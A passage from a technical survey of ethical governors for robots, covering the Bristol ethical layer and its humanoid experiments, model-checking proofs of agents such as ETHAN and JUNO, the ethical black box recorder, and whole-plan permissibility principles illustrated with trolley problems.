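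Winfield later doubted that anyone should build such robots for safety-critical uses. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) gives his reasons. His colleague Dieter Vanderelst had shown on a later Bristol robot that reversing the sign of one value made a helpful robot aggressive. An unscrupulous manufacturer or a careless user with access to the settings could make that change, but Winfield worried most about hackers altering a whole fleet of driverless cars. The 2014 formula has a similar weakness, because reversing the sign of w₃ would reward the robot for putting people in danger.

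## Letting the governor add options of its own, 2016 to 2019

The consequence engine of 2014 could simulate every action on its list because its designers had reduced part of the floor to 30 points. The Bristol laboratory's next ethical robot, a humanoid, worked from a shortlist of at most five options drawn up by its controller. Dennis and Fisher noticed that this moved some of the ethics from the governor to the controller.

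Vanderelst and Winfield, who built the robot, explain in the 2017 journal version of their paper how its controller listed the options. It used the direction of the person's gaze to guess which of two objects, A or B, the person was heading for. It then listed A, B and three points along the person's predicted path, and dropped any point that the robot could not reach before the person did. A controller that only had to get the robot to B would not need to predict where a person was going. If an engineer had moved the governor to a robot with an ordinary controller, the governor would have had only A and B to choose from.

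Dennis and Fisher argued that a governor sometimes needs to suggest a course of action as well as judge one. Paul Bremner had told them that researchers at Bristol were trying to make the governor itself request options when the controller's options were not ethical enough. Dennis and Fisher expected this to be the first concrete system of its kind. In their own proposed architecture, they left open whether the governor could request new plans.

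### An ethical layer with a feedback signal

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) described such a governor in *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier preprint of the same work. They called it an ethical layer and gave it four modules.

The generation module produces options that the controller might not. In a factory, for example, a robot should always consider stopping a person who approaches dangerous equipment, whatever its current task. The prediction module predicts the outcome of each option. It can look up stored links between actions and outcomes, which is quick, or run a simulation, which takes more computing but also works in situations new to the robot. The evaluation module gives each outcome a score or a pass-or-fail verdict, and can then impose an option on the controller or forbid it. The interpretation module turns the result into an explanation for an untrained user,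 for example that the robot kept a woman out of room 221 because the room was dangerous.

A signal also runs from evaluation back to the generation module, which produces more options if none is satisfactory. The signal can include the predicted outcome, so that the new options address the specific problem. For example, if the simulation predicts that opening the door to room 221 would hit somebody, the generation module could propose warning that person first. Without the signal, the module would have only the robot's current sensor readings, which don't show a collision that has not happened yet. Vanderelst and Winfield expected the signal to matter most for robots with many possible actions, because no module could list them all in advance.

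Arkin's governor notified the planner after a veto and left the replanning to it, whereas the ethical layer looks for new options itself.

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental machinery as other decisions. They gave five engineering reasons for keeping the layer separate in a robot:

- Designers could use one standard layer on many kinds of robot.
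- The layer can act as a fail-safe, checking behaviour just before the robot carries it out.
- Engineers can examine the layer, and perhaps prove things about it, without analysing the rest of the robot.
- Different users and workplaces could have different versions.
- The layer holds all the data behind its decisions, so it can supply a report after a failure.

The hope of a standard layer seems the weakest of these, because the simulation needs a model of the particular robot's controller and the generation module has to know what that robot can do. If versions can be swapped, somebody can also install a harmful one, a danger that *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes.

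### What the 2016 robot tested

The robot in the preprint was a minimal version with no interpretation module. Its generation module always listed A and B, and added three evenly spaced points on the person's path whenever the person was moving. The list did not depend on whether A and B were acceptable, so the trials could not test the feedback signal.

In the main experiments, a second humanoid stood in for the person. The robot avoided a hazard, obeyed an order to approach one, and blocked the person's way to one even when it had orders to go elsewhere. Vanderelst and Winfield did not foresee the result of an extra test, in which two stand-ins headed at different speeds for A and B, both now dangerous. The robot saved the slower one, although a reasonable plan would have been to stop the one closest to danger and then try to reach the other.

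The behaviour followed from the layer's rules. The layer compared single destinations by the total safety each would produce, and stopping the slower person, who was further from danger, gave the higher total. It could not consider stopping one person and then the other, because each option was a single destination. Vanderelst and Winfield looked to formal verification for the solution. Verification might have exposed the behaviour beforehand, but changing it would have required a different scoring rule or options made of more than one move.

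The journal version moved generation into the controller and left out the feedback signal, which produced the arrangement that Dennis and Fisher criticized.

### One decision, step by step

In 2019, Bremner and colleagues moved the generation of options back into the ethical layer and built a trigger for it. They replaced the earlier scoring formula with a BDI agent, a program that makes decisions using explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions, so that people can read and check its reasons. Few roboticists know the specialized languages for such programs, but many already use Python, so the group wrote a Python library.

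Each decision goes as follows:

1. The controller proposes its tasks, which in the tests were "walk to A" and "walk to B".
2. The Simulation Module simulates each task. It assumes that the person walks straight to whichever object lies closest to their line of travel and does not know which objects are dangerous. It also assumes that the person and the robot both stop if they come within 0.5 m of each other.
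3. The Ethical Decision Module, which contains the BDI agent, checks how close the person would end up to danger. If the distance is below a threshold for every task, the agent adds the belief that it needs proactive tasks, and a rule then calls the Planner Module.
4. The Planner Module adds three points on the person's predicted path. One is the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are evenly spaced further along.
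5. The Simulation Module simulates these as well.
6. The Ethical Decision Module ranks all five tasks and passes the best one down to the robot's action layer.

The cycle repeats about once a second, so the robot can correct its course as the person moves.

The ranking applies Asimov's laws in order: the person's safety, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. A lower law counts only if the higher ones leave two tasks level. Write d(a) for the person's predicted distance from the hazard under task a, and T for the threshold. Task a beats task b on the person's safety if

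d(a) ≥ T > d(b), or T > d(a) > d(b).

If both tasks keep the person at least T away, they tie and the next law applies. Obedience is judged by how close each task brings the robot to the place the person ordered it to go, and self-preservation by the robot's distance from the hazard. If the tasks still tie, one of two extra rules can apply. When the person is far from danger, the robot chooses the point where it would wait longest for the person, which leaves room for errors in the predicted paths. When the person is close to danger, the robot chooses the shortest walk, because it may fall while walking.

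With this ranking, progress on the errand can no longer outweigh somebody's safety, as it could in the 2014 formula. The threshold also stops small sensor errors from changing the choice when two tasks are both safe enough. Small errors still matter near the threshold, because if it is set at 1.5 m, a task that leaves the person 1.49 m from the hazard fails and one that leaves them 1.51 m away passes. Setting the thresholds is also an ethical choice, and Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for danger to the robot could make it more likely to protect itself.

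### A worked interception

In the group's tests, the person walked at about 0.02 m/s and the robot at about 0.04 m/s. Suppose the person starts at (0, 0) and walks towards hazard A at (0, 2.5), while the robot starts at (1, 0) and the safe object B is at (2, 2.5). These positions are invented and given in metres.

To reach the point (0, y) on the person's path, the person needs y/0.02 seconds and the robot needs √(1 + y²)/0.04 seconds. The two times are equal when 1 + y² = 4y², so the earliest interception point is at y = 1/√3, or about 0.58 m along the path. Both would get there after 29 seconds, with the person still 1.92 m from the hazard. If the other two points divide the rest of the path into thirds, they are 1.22 m and 1.86 m from the start of the path.

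The table shows where everyone would end up under the rule about stopping 0.5 m apart, assuming that both stop 0.5 m short of an object, as in the group's tests.

| Task | Person's final distance from A | Robot's final distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to A | 0.93 m | 0.50 m |
| Walk to B | 0.50 m | 1.87 m |
| Intercept at 0.58 m | 2.21 m | 2.27 m |
| Intercept at 1.22 m | 2.06 m | 1.87 m |
| Intercept at 1.86 m | 1.14 m | 0.64 m |

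With a threshold of 1.5 m, A and B both fail, so the agent calls the Planner Module. Two of the three new points pass, but the last leaves the person too close to the hazard. If the robot headed for the earliest point, it would come within 0.5 m of the person after only 14 seconds, and the person would stop 0.29 m along the path.

The two passing points also keep the robot more than 1.5 m from the hazard, so they rank equally under Asimov's laws. The extra rule about waiting then favours the point at 1.22 m. According to the planned times, the robot would get there 21.5 seconds before the person, but it would have no time to spare at 0.58 m. This choice leaves the person 15 cm closer to the hazard, which doesn't affect the ranking because both distances are above the threshold.

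### Five experiments with two humanoids

Bremner and colleagues tested the layer with two NAO humanoids, one standing in for the person, in a 3 m by 2.5 m arena. Four cameras tracked both robots. A was dangerous and B was safe. They counted anyone within 1 m of A as in danger, and set the thresholds at 1.5 m to allow for errors in the simulation.

| Experiment | Person | Robot's errand | What the robot did |
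|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, its own goal | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, on the person's orders | Went to A |
| Save the person | Walks to A | B, its own goal | Stopped the person, then went to B |
| Save and obey | Walks to A | A, on the person's orders | Stopped the person, then went to A |
| Save with extra rules | Walks to A | B, its own goal | Stopped the person closer to A, then went to B |

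In the third experiment, A, B and the last interception point all left the person too close to danger. The other two interception points kept the person safe but brought the robot closer to the hazard than its threshold allowed. The robot chose the one further from the hazard. Its predictions of walking times were slightly wrong, so it reached the person from the side instead of meeting them on the path, but the person still stopped.

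The group switched on the extra rules only for the fifth experiment. They also reduced the danger distance to 0.5 m and the thresholds to 1 m because the arena was small. The robot now chose the middle point for its longer wait, and it reached the person's path before the person did. The interception was cleaner but much closer to the hazard.

The robot obeyed the laws in the right order each time, but the experiments provide limited evidence about generating options. Only the last three called the Planner Module, because the person stood still in the first two, and all three had the same hazard in the same place. The group presents one trial of each experiment, which it describes as representative of several, and gives no success rate. By contrast, the 2014 robot was tested in 33 runs with two people in danger, which showed how often it failed.

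The robots' slowness also made the task easier. In the worked example, the robot had to reach the person before they had walked 1 m in order to stop them 1.5 m from the hazard. The person took 50 seconds to walk that metre, so the robot could stand still for 27 seconds and still arrive in time. Somebody walking at an ordinary 1.3 m/s would cover the same distance in less than 0.8 seconds, which is shorter than one decision cycle.

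### When an adequate option ends the search

The Planner Module runs only when every task from the controller leaves the person too close to danger, so the layer can miss a safer option when one task passes. In the worked example, if the threshold were 0.9 m instead of 1.5 m, walking to A would pass, because the robot would happen to get in the person's way and stop them 0.93 m from the hazard. The agent would not call the Planner Module, and the robot would walk to A. The interception at 0.58 m would have stopped the person 2.21 m from the hazard.

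The argument for stopping early is that the layer interferes with the robot's task only when it has to, and spends no time simulating extra options when the controller's own are safe. If 0.9 m really is a safe distance, little is lost. But the threshold then determines both how much danger is acceptable and whether the layer looks for a better option. A designer who sets it low to avoid needless interruptions also causes the robot to accept worse outcomes.

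The trigger also depends only on danger to the person. Suppose A and B were both dangerous to the robot and nobody else was at risk. The robot would walk to the less dangerous one, because standing still is not on the controller's list and nothing would prompt the layer to add it. The 2014 engine always included standing still among its options.

If all five tasks fail, the layer picks the best of them without widening the search, although the Planner Module can run again a second later with updated positions. The 2016 design was more ambitious, because its signal to the generation module could include what had gone wrong. The 2019 trigger only starts the Planner Module, which always returns three places to stand.

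### Options that the rule of thumb leaves out

For a single person on a straight path, those three places are a good choice. In the worked example, the robot's best route would stop the person after 13.4 seconds instead of 14.4, and only 2 cm earlier on the path. But Bremner and colleagues concede that the rule does not generalize well, and that its plans are unlikely to be the best possible even in their own test case. A similar rule would be hard to write for a crowded room, where blocking one person might push another towards the hazard.

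It also leaves out every action except walking. A spoken warning would reach the person long before the robot did, and the hardware could have given one, since in the 2016 trials the stand-in spoke its orders aloud and the robot recognized them. But the simulation assumes that the person does not know which objects are dangerous, and it cannot represent a warning changing that, so it would predict that a warning has no effect. By contrast, the robot in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* could walk to one of two buttons, point to either with its arm, or do nothing, and its simulation assumed that the person would follow the pointing. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a governor may also need to ask questions. For example, a home robot could check that a smoker knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke.

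Adding kinds of action makes the list longer, which gives the simulator more to do in each cycle. Proofs about the ranking also get harder. They took under a minute for two tasks but about three days for three.

### Guided sampling

Bremner and colleagues proposed replacing the rule of thumb with Bayesian optimization, a method for searching many possibilities with few tests. The layer would simulate a few plans and fit a statistical model to their scores. The model would estimate how well untested plans might do and how uncertain each estimate was. The layer would then simulate a plan whose estimate was promising or very uncertain, update the model and repeat. This comes close to the search that Vanderelst and Winfield had in mind in 2016, because each result influences the next proposal.

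The governor seems to have time for more than three extra simulations. The 2014 engine ran 30 simple simulations in half a second, and the group chose the humanoid's one-second cycle partly to avoid overloading its controller with commands.

The group saw that Bayesian optimization would be difficult to use because it needs a single score for each plan, while the Ethical Decision Module compares plans law by law. Combining danger, obedience and self-preservation into one number would bring back the kind of formula that the BDI agent had replaced. The damage would be limited if the score only guided the search and the module still made the final choice by applying the laws. A bad score could not then make the module choose a harmful plan over a better one on the list, but it could steer the search away from the least harmful plan and so keep that plan off the list.

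No published governor with guided sampling seems to have followed, although one may exist under another name. The closest work may be *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), which adds an ethical principle to the planner's model as a restriction and runs the planner again. Any plan it returns satisfies the principle, and if the restricted problem has no solution, no permissible plan exists. A sampler that finds nothing cannot establish that no permissible plan exists. But the method relies on the planner's own search, and it is designed to explain a robot's behaviour to people by producing contrasting plans.

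### The ethical black box

The 2019 layer also contains a recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Bremner and colleagues thought that people would need to follow the reasoning from the sensor data to the decision, as well as see the data. Their recorder therefore stores each option and its scores, along with the agent's beliefs, the rules it applied and the result of each comparison. The group used these logs to explain the robot's choices in the five experiments. They also wanted outsiders to have access to such logs, and criticized car companies for letting only their own experts read the data from partly autonomous vehicles.

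An investigator could see from such a log that A and B had failed and that the agent had called the Planner Module. But the log contains only the options that someone or something generated. If a shouted warning would have saved the person but was not among them, the investigator would have to think of it independently.

Rejected options got less attention in later work on the recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. It has fields for motor commands, sensor readings, camera images and sound, and one for a decision and its reason. All the fields for operating data are optional except the robot's clock time and a checksum. No field is specifically for options a governor considered and rejected, though manufacturers can define their own fields. When the memory is full, new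 records overwrite the oldest.

Under the draft standard, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft also suggests using the log to let the robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" The robot would have to read the log to do this, which the drafters admit would break their rule.

In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield reports that his project had built and tested model recorders for several robots, including the e-puck. He calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends ethical black boxes for AI systems in general, but warns that designers must still decide what to record and where to store it.

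A mock accident in February 2024 showed how much depends on those decisions. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) fitted a recorder to a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. The suit had no ethical governor, so this tested only the recorder. Volunteers acted out a scuffle in which a supervisor fell, then an accident in which a box dropped on the wearer. Two other volunteers, who did not know the script, then investigated. Every value in the log fell to zero when the box dropped, so they could tell that the suit had lost power. They were much less sure whether the wearer had pushed the supervisor. The log contained no arm movement at that moment, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of it.

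## Proving that a governor picks the least bad option, 2013 to 2021

A laboratory trial shows what a governor does in the situations researchers stage, and Bremner and colleagues staged only five. From 2013, researchers at the University of Liverpool and their collaborators also tried to cover untested situations by proving that a governor always picks the least bad option on its list. They used model checking, in which a program automatically examines every state that another program can reach.

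### Feeding a governor every input

Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* illustrates the method with a BDI agent that has two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither. The checker runs the agent on all four combinations and looks for a case where the agent believes there is an obstacle but doesn't try to stop. If a programmer had put the path rule first, the checker would find such a case when the sensors report both.

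BDI agents suit this method because their beliefs can be true-or-false statements, which have a finite number of combinations, instead of measurements such as a distance in metres, which could take any value. The Liverpool group's checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent until it needs outside information, then supplies one possible answer. When the run ends, or reaches a state already examined, AJPF goes back and supplies a different answer.

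The checker takes every belief as given, so its proofs cover what the agent tries to do, not whether its beliefs are true or its actions succeed. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that one can show an agent acts for the right reasons, even though nobody can show that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

### ETHAN and the aircraft without brakes

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented ETHAN, a language for programming BDI agents that can compare plans ethically. They tried it on a simulated unmanned civilian aircraft and hoped that proofs would help such aircraft get certified.

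An ETHAN aircraft normally follows plans that engineers have checked against the Rules of the Air, which pilots must obey. The designers assume that these plans are ethical. The aircraft's agent reasons about ethics only when no plan fits the situation or when a plan it tried has failed. It then requests new plans from an external planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Arkin's governor would block a plan that broke a prohibition, but ETHAN lets the aircraft follow a bad plan if all the others are worse.

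Each concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. The number of concerns of rank k that plan p might violate is nₖ(p). To compare two plans, the agent finds the highest rank at which these numbers differ and prefers the plan with the lower number at that rank.

In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The planner returns three plans.

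| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | The manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, because the worst that can happen there has rank 2. Going straight on puts only one concern at risk, but it is the most serious one. In another example, the aircraft is low on fuel. Landing in a field with people violates concerns of ranks 5 and 2, landing in a field with power lines violates concerns of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, and landing on an empty road violates concerns of ranks 4 and 2. The rank 5 violation rules out the field with people. The other two plans tie at rank 4, and the road is better because it violates no concern of rank 3.

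Under this ordering, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one. The ordering also ignores how likely or how bad a violation would be, so a one-in-a-million risk of hitting the manned aircraft would count as worse than near-certain damage to the runway lights.

The group proved properties of a third example, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn (one concern of rank 2), an emergency landing (ranks 2, 3 and 4) and a return to base (rank 4). AJPF explored every case in which the intruder might appear or disappear, and so every order in which the aircraft might try the plans. The group reports four properties, which together mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds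 and covered 54 states.

These four properties don't cover the whole ordering. If the left turn fails, the agent should return to base, because both remaining plans violate the rank 4 concern but the landing also violates two others. An agent that chose the landing instead would still satisfy all four properties. The group noted that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

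Later checks varied other inputs. According to Dennis, one check used unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns. Another kept the plans and their consequences fixed but varied which plans were available, to confirm that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no field to land in.

In all these proofs, the plans and their labels were inputs. The group wrote its example planners by hand, with the plans and labels already in them. None of the three plans for avoiding the intruder was to climb, so even if climbing would have been safe, the agent would still have chosen the left turn and every proof would still have held.

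### The consequence engine on a five-by-five grid

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the Bristol consequence engine on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, because model checking needs a finite number of states and a robot on a real floor can be in infinitely many positions. The robot and two people started along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

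The rebuilt engine replaced the weighted sum with a filter that handles one party at a time, in order of priority:

1. Add up the predicted harm to people under each action, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
2. From those, keep only the actions with the least harm to the robot.
3. From what is left, the robot takes the action that brings it closest to its goal.

Like the rule published in 2014, the filter puts people's safety first. The group points out that one might accept a robot passing a little too close to somebody if that saved the robot from destruction, but the filter cannot express such exceptions.

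AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole was between the robot and the person, and the robot would have fallen in on the way. The group then added two statements to the model, one for when a person was in danger and one for when the robot had a safe path to that person. They could then prove the weaker property that a person in danger never falls in if the robot has a safe path to them.

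They proved this for both people, which surprised them, because they expected that if both moved towards the hole at once, the robot would have to abandon someone it could have reached. But the robot always began by moving to the far corner, near its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person whenever both were in danger. The property held because its condition was never met when both people were in danger, which was the most important case.

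The group also exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first person never fell in, and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The simulated robot therefore always kept at least one person out of the hole and kept both out 28% of the time, whereas the e-puck had kept at least one out 58% of the time and both out 9% of the time. These results are hard to compare because the simulated robot could cross the floor in one step and the simulated people moved at random, whereas the e-pucks standing in for people had moved steadily.

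In a separate proof without the grid, the checker gave the engine four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, if the engine selected an action that put a person in the hole, all the other actions did too. This result doesn't depend on how people or robots move, but it assumes that the predicted outcomes are right.

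### From two options to three

Bremner and colleagues wanted a proof about the governor that actually ran on the 2019 robot, so they wrote software that automatically translated the Ethical Decision Module's Python rules into a form that AJPF could check.

For each pair of tasks and each of Asimov's laws, the checker was told only whether the first task was better, the second was better, or they tied. It received no distances. It also tried both possibilities for whether the person was close to danger, and both orderings of the tasks by walking distance and by waiting time. The group wrote one property for each law. The first-law property is that if the agent picks task 1, then either task 1 keeps the person far enough from danger or task 2 would leave the person in greater danger.

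| Options | Restrictions on the verdicts | States | Time for each law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Verdicts must be consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The amount of computation rises so fast because the number of verdicts depends on the number of pairs of tasks. Two tasks form one pair, so three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations of verdicts, leaving aside the extra rules about walking and waiting. Three tasks form three pairs and give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. Five tasks form ten pairs and give 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion.

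Many of these combinations are impossible. Without restrictions, the checker will consider a case where task A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. No task is best in such a cycle, so the agent picks none. When the group tried to prove that the agent always picks a task, AJPF quickly returned a counterexample of this kind. They then required the verdicts to be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. With this rule, AJPF completed the proof in about three days.

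The restriction seems reasonable because comparisons between real distances can't form a cycle, and the group gives informal proofs that the agent's comparisons are transitive. They also suggest running a monitor on the robot to detect when real conditions violate an assumption behind the proof. But transitivity alone would not make a proof for five options practical. It cuts the combinations for three tasks from 19,683 to 6,859 and leaves about 76 billion for five.

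### Whether three options are enough

The robot compared five options: A, B and the Planner Module's three interception points. Bremner and colleagues argue that the proof for three options is sufficient because the ethical layer generates three additional tasks, but this overlooks A and B, which were already on the list. They themselves refer to five alternatives when describing the trial in which the robot saves the person.

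They could have made a better argument. The agent picks a task only if it beats every other task in a one-to-one comparison, and the property for each law concerns only the chosen task and one rival. Adding a fourth or fifth task can't make such a property false, because the chosen task must still beat that rival. Extra tasks could only cause a problem by creating a cycle with no winner. If the comparisons are transitive, no cycle of any length can form, so five tasks have a winner just as three do.

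The conclusion therefore probably holds for five. But it depends on transitivity, which the group assumed in the three-day run and supported with proofs by hand. It also depends on the program comparing every pair, and on the group's assumption that no two tasks have equal scores. If the two best tasks had identical scores throughout, neither would beat the other and the agent would pick nothing.

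### Cheaper proofs

Much of the verification time was due to the tool, AJPF, which runs the agent's program instead of a simplified model of it and explores the whole state space again for each property. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) cite a property that took AJPF 9 hours to check and another checker, SPIN, 65 seconds. Their method translates programs written in the agent language vGOAL into input for two fast checkers, and they tested it on a logistics system with three mobile robots.

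More recent figures suggest that checking 1.7 million states need not take days. *TraceFix* (2026) reports checking models of up to 7.7 million states in under a minute each. The times are not directly comparable, because those were compact models of how software agents coordinate, and a state of a running Java program holds far more information. Jamroga (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, instead reduces the number of states by removing variables from the agents' descriptions before building the full model.

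Bremner and colleagues recommended building a checker for Python itself. AJPF is slow because it checks real Java code, but they had given it a translation of Python, so the check was slow and still didn't cover the code that the robot ran. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests checkers for one style of Python program. One of them did very well on programs with few events, but its running time rose sharply as the number of events grew. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) instead represents ethical decisions as Petri nets, a type of diagram with exact mathematical rules. No one appears to have repeated the 2019 proof with five options on a faster checker.

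The time needed for checking matters less if the rules stay fixed. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends AJPF, and notes that the checking happens before the robot runs and so does not slow it down. But an owner who changes a setting at home probably won't wait three days for a proof, as a manufacturer could.

### Rules that change with the situation

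Owners may well want to change settings, and the right rule can also depend on the time of day. ETHAN had a separate ranking of concerns for each phase of flight, but its designers had to know every phase in advance, and the aircraft could be in only one at a time. If two situations overlapped, the agent might have no way to compare a concern ranked only in the first with one ranked only in the second.

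*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents JUNO, an agent that updates its own rules. Each update has a condition, such as "it is night", and a list of changes. In every cycle, the agent returns to its default rules, applies every update whose condition is true, works out which actions the resulting rules permit, and picks one.

JUNO was tested on an imaginary smart home that could turn on the lights, switch on a games console to keep the children quiet, or evacuate the house. A utilitarian version, which adds up good and bad consequences, used the console whenever noisy children disturbed a parent watching television or wrapping presents. A Kantian version, which may not use people merely as a means, used it only when the parent was wrapping presents, because the children would benefit from the presents.

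AJPF checked every combination and sequence of situations and proved that, in both versions, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. If a change to the rules broke this property, the checker would return a situation in which the agent failed, which could help the owner correct the mistake. The designers avoided conflicts by requiring any two updates that can apply together to agree on every value they both set, and left real conflicts for later work. *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, proposes a road vehicle that gets a new set of values for each traffic scenario and hands control to the driver if two plans score the same. They had not yet built it.

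The fire property is worth proving, even if it may look obvious, because Dennis also describes a smart home that would not evacuate. Turning on the lights scores −1, leaving the house −1 and being safe 10. Being able to see scores 2 in some situations and 0 in others. People can leave only if they can see, and the system may take an action only if the scores of its consequences add up to more than zero. Suppose a fire starts in the dark when being able to see scores 0. The rules forbid turning on the lights, which totals −1, and ordering an evacuation in the dark, which achieves nothing and totals 0. Turning on the lights and then evacuating would total 8, but the system judges each action separately.

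Each of those values looks harmless, and a family might have approved them all. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting people's values is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. It is then unclear which properties to prove, especially for dilemmas with no agreed answer. Dennis suggests proving that the system follows its own theory, checking that it meets basic requirements such as safety and the law, and testing it on specific cases.

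### What a guarantee over the feasible set would need

The smart home's list of plans lacked the best one, just as the aircraft's list lacked climbing. *Formal Raising* (2026) accurately describes the ETHAN result as showing that the agent picks the most ethical plan available under a given policy. "Available" here means in P, the proposed set. A governor can pass all of these proofs and still choose an action much worse than the best one in F, the feasible set.

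Suppose harm can be measured on a single scale. As before, h(a) is the harm that action a would really do. Write ĥ(a) for the harm that the governor predicts. The proofs concern the chosen action, c, and establish that

ĥ(c) = min {ĥ(a) : a in P}.

A guarantee about real harm over the whole feasible set needs two more facts. The predictions must be accurate to within some error δ for every action in P. The list must also include an action whose harm is within some margin ε of the lowest possible:

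min {h(a) : a in P} ≤ min {h(a) : a in F} + ε.

Let b be the least harmful action in P. Then h(c) ≤ ĥ(c) + δ ≤ ĥ(b) + δ ≤ h(b) + 2δ, and so

h(c) ≤ min {h(a) : a in F} + ε + 2δ.

The proofs from 2013 to 2021 establish only the middle step, ĥ(c) ≤ ĥ(b). None of them limits δ, because the checker takes the predictions or labels as given. The grid version of the engine comes closest to limiting ε, because its list included every one-move option. But it left out two-move routes around the hole, which might have saved a person who paused.

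*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that could help with ε by proving that no plan costs less than some amount B. Each certificate contains a condition on pairs of a situation and the cost of reaching it. The certificate proves that the condition is true at the start, that no action can make it false, and that it is false wherever the robot has reached its goal for less than B. Therefore, no plan can reach the goal for less than B. An independent program can check the certificate without relying on the planner.

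If the cost of each action were the harm it does, a certificate could show that the best plan on a governor's list was also the best in F, or that no acceptable plan existed. Dold and colleagues do not apply the method to ethics. The method needs a finite list of actions with known effects and costs that add up, so it is poorly suited to situations such as a person walking across a room. The certificate also covers only the actions in the planner's model, and that model could again leave out a spoken warning.

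## Putting ethical rules inside the planner's search, 2018 to 2025

Dennis's smart home rejected evacuation during a fire because it evaluated each action separately. Several research groups have instead put the ethical rules inside the planner, where the rules can apply to a whole plan. If the search misses acceptable plans, these groups change what it searches for.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), call governors "myopic" because they consider only the robot's immediate reaction at each time step. This is accurate for Arkin's governor, which received one response at a time. It is less accurate for Bremner and colleagues' governor, which simulated a whole walk, although each option was still a single destination.

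### Judging a whole plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2018), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel defined what it means for a whole plan to be permissible. They pointed out that a utilitarian who judged each step alone would forbid any step that makes things temporarily worse, even if the best outcome depends on it. Their work used symbolic planners, which describe the world as a list of facts and each action by the facts it requires and changes. They added events outside the robot's control and a number for every action and fact, negative for bad ones and positive for good ones.

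Their test cases are two trolley problems, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one, pulling a lever diverts the tram onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, pushing a big man off a bridge stops the tram and kills him. Five deaths count −5, one death counts −1, pushing somebody counts −1 in itself, and pulling a lever counts 0. The principles are as follows:

- The duty-based principle (deontology) permits a plan if no action in it is bad in itself.
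- The utilitarian principle permits a plan if the robot could not have reached a better final state.
- Do-no-harm permits a plan if every bad fact at the end would still be there had the robot skipped any part of the plan.
- Do-no-instrumental-harm permits harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal.
- Double effect permits a plan if no action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state contains more good than bad.
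- The Asimovian principle, which Lindner and colleagues added in 2019, permits a plan only if no other plan would have prevented any of the harm that remains at the end.

| Principle | Information the check needs | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Value of each action | Yes | No | Easy |
| Utilitarian | Value of every fact, and every state the robot could reach | Yes | Yes | As hard as planning |
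| Do-no-harm | Which facts are bad, and what happens if the robot skips actions | No | No | Hard |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Which facts are bad, the goal, and what happens without each harmful effect | Yes | No | Hard |
| Double effect | Values of actions and facts, the goal, and what happens without each harmful effect | Yes | No | Hard |
| Asimovian | Which facts are bad, and every other plan the robot could carry out | No | No | As hard as planning |

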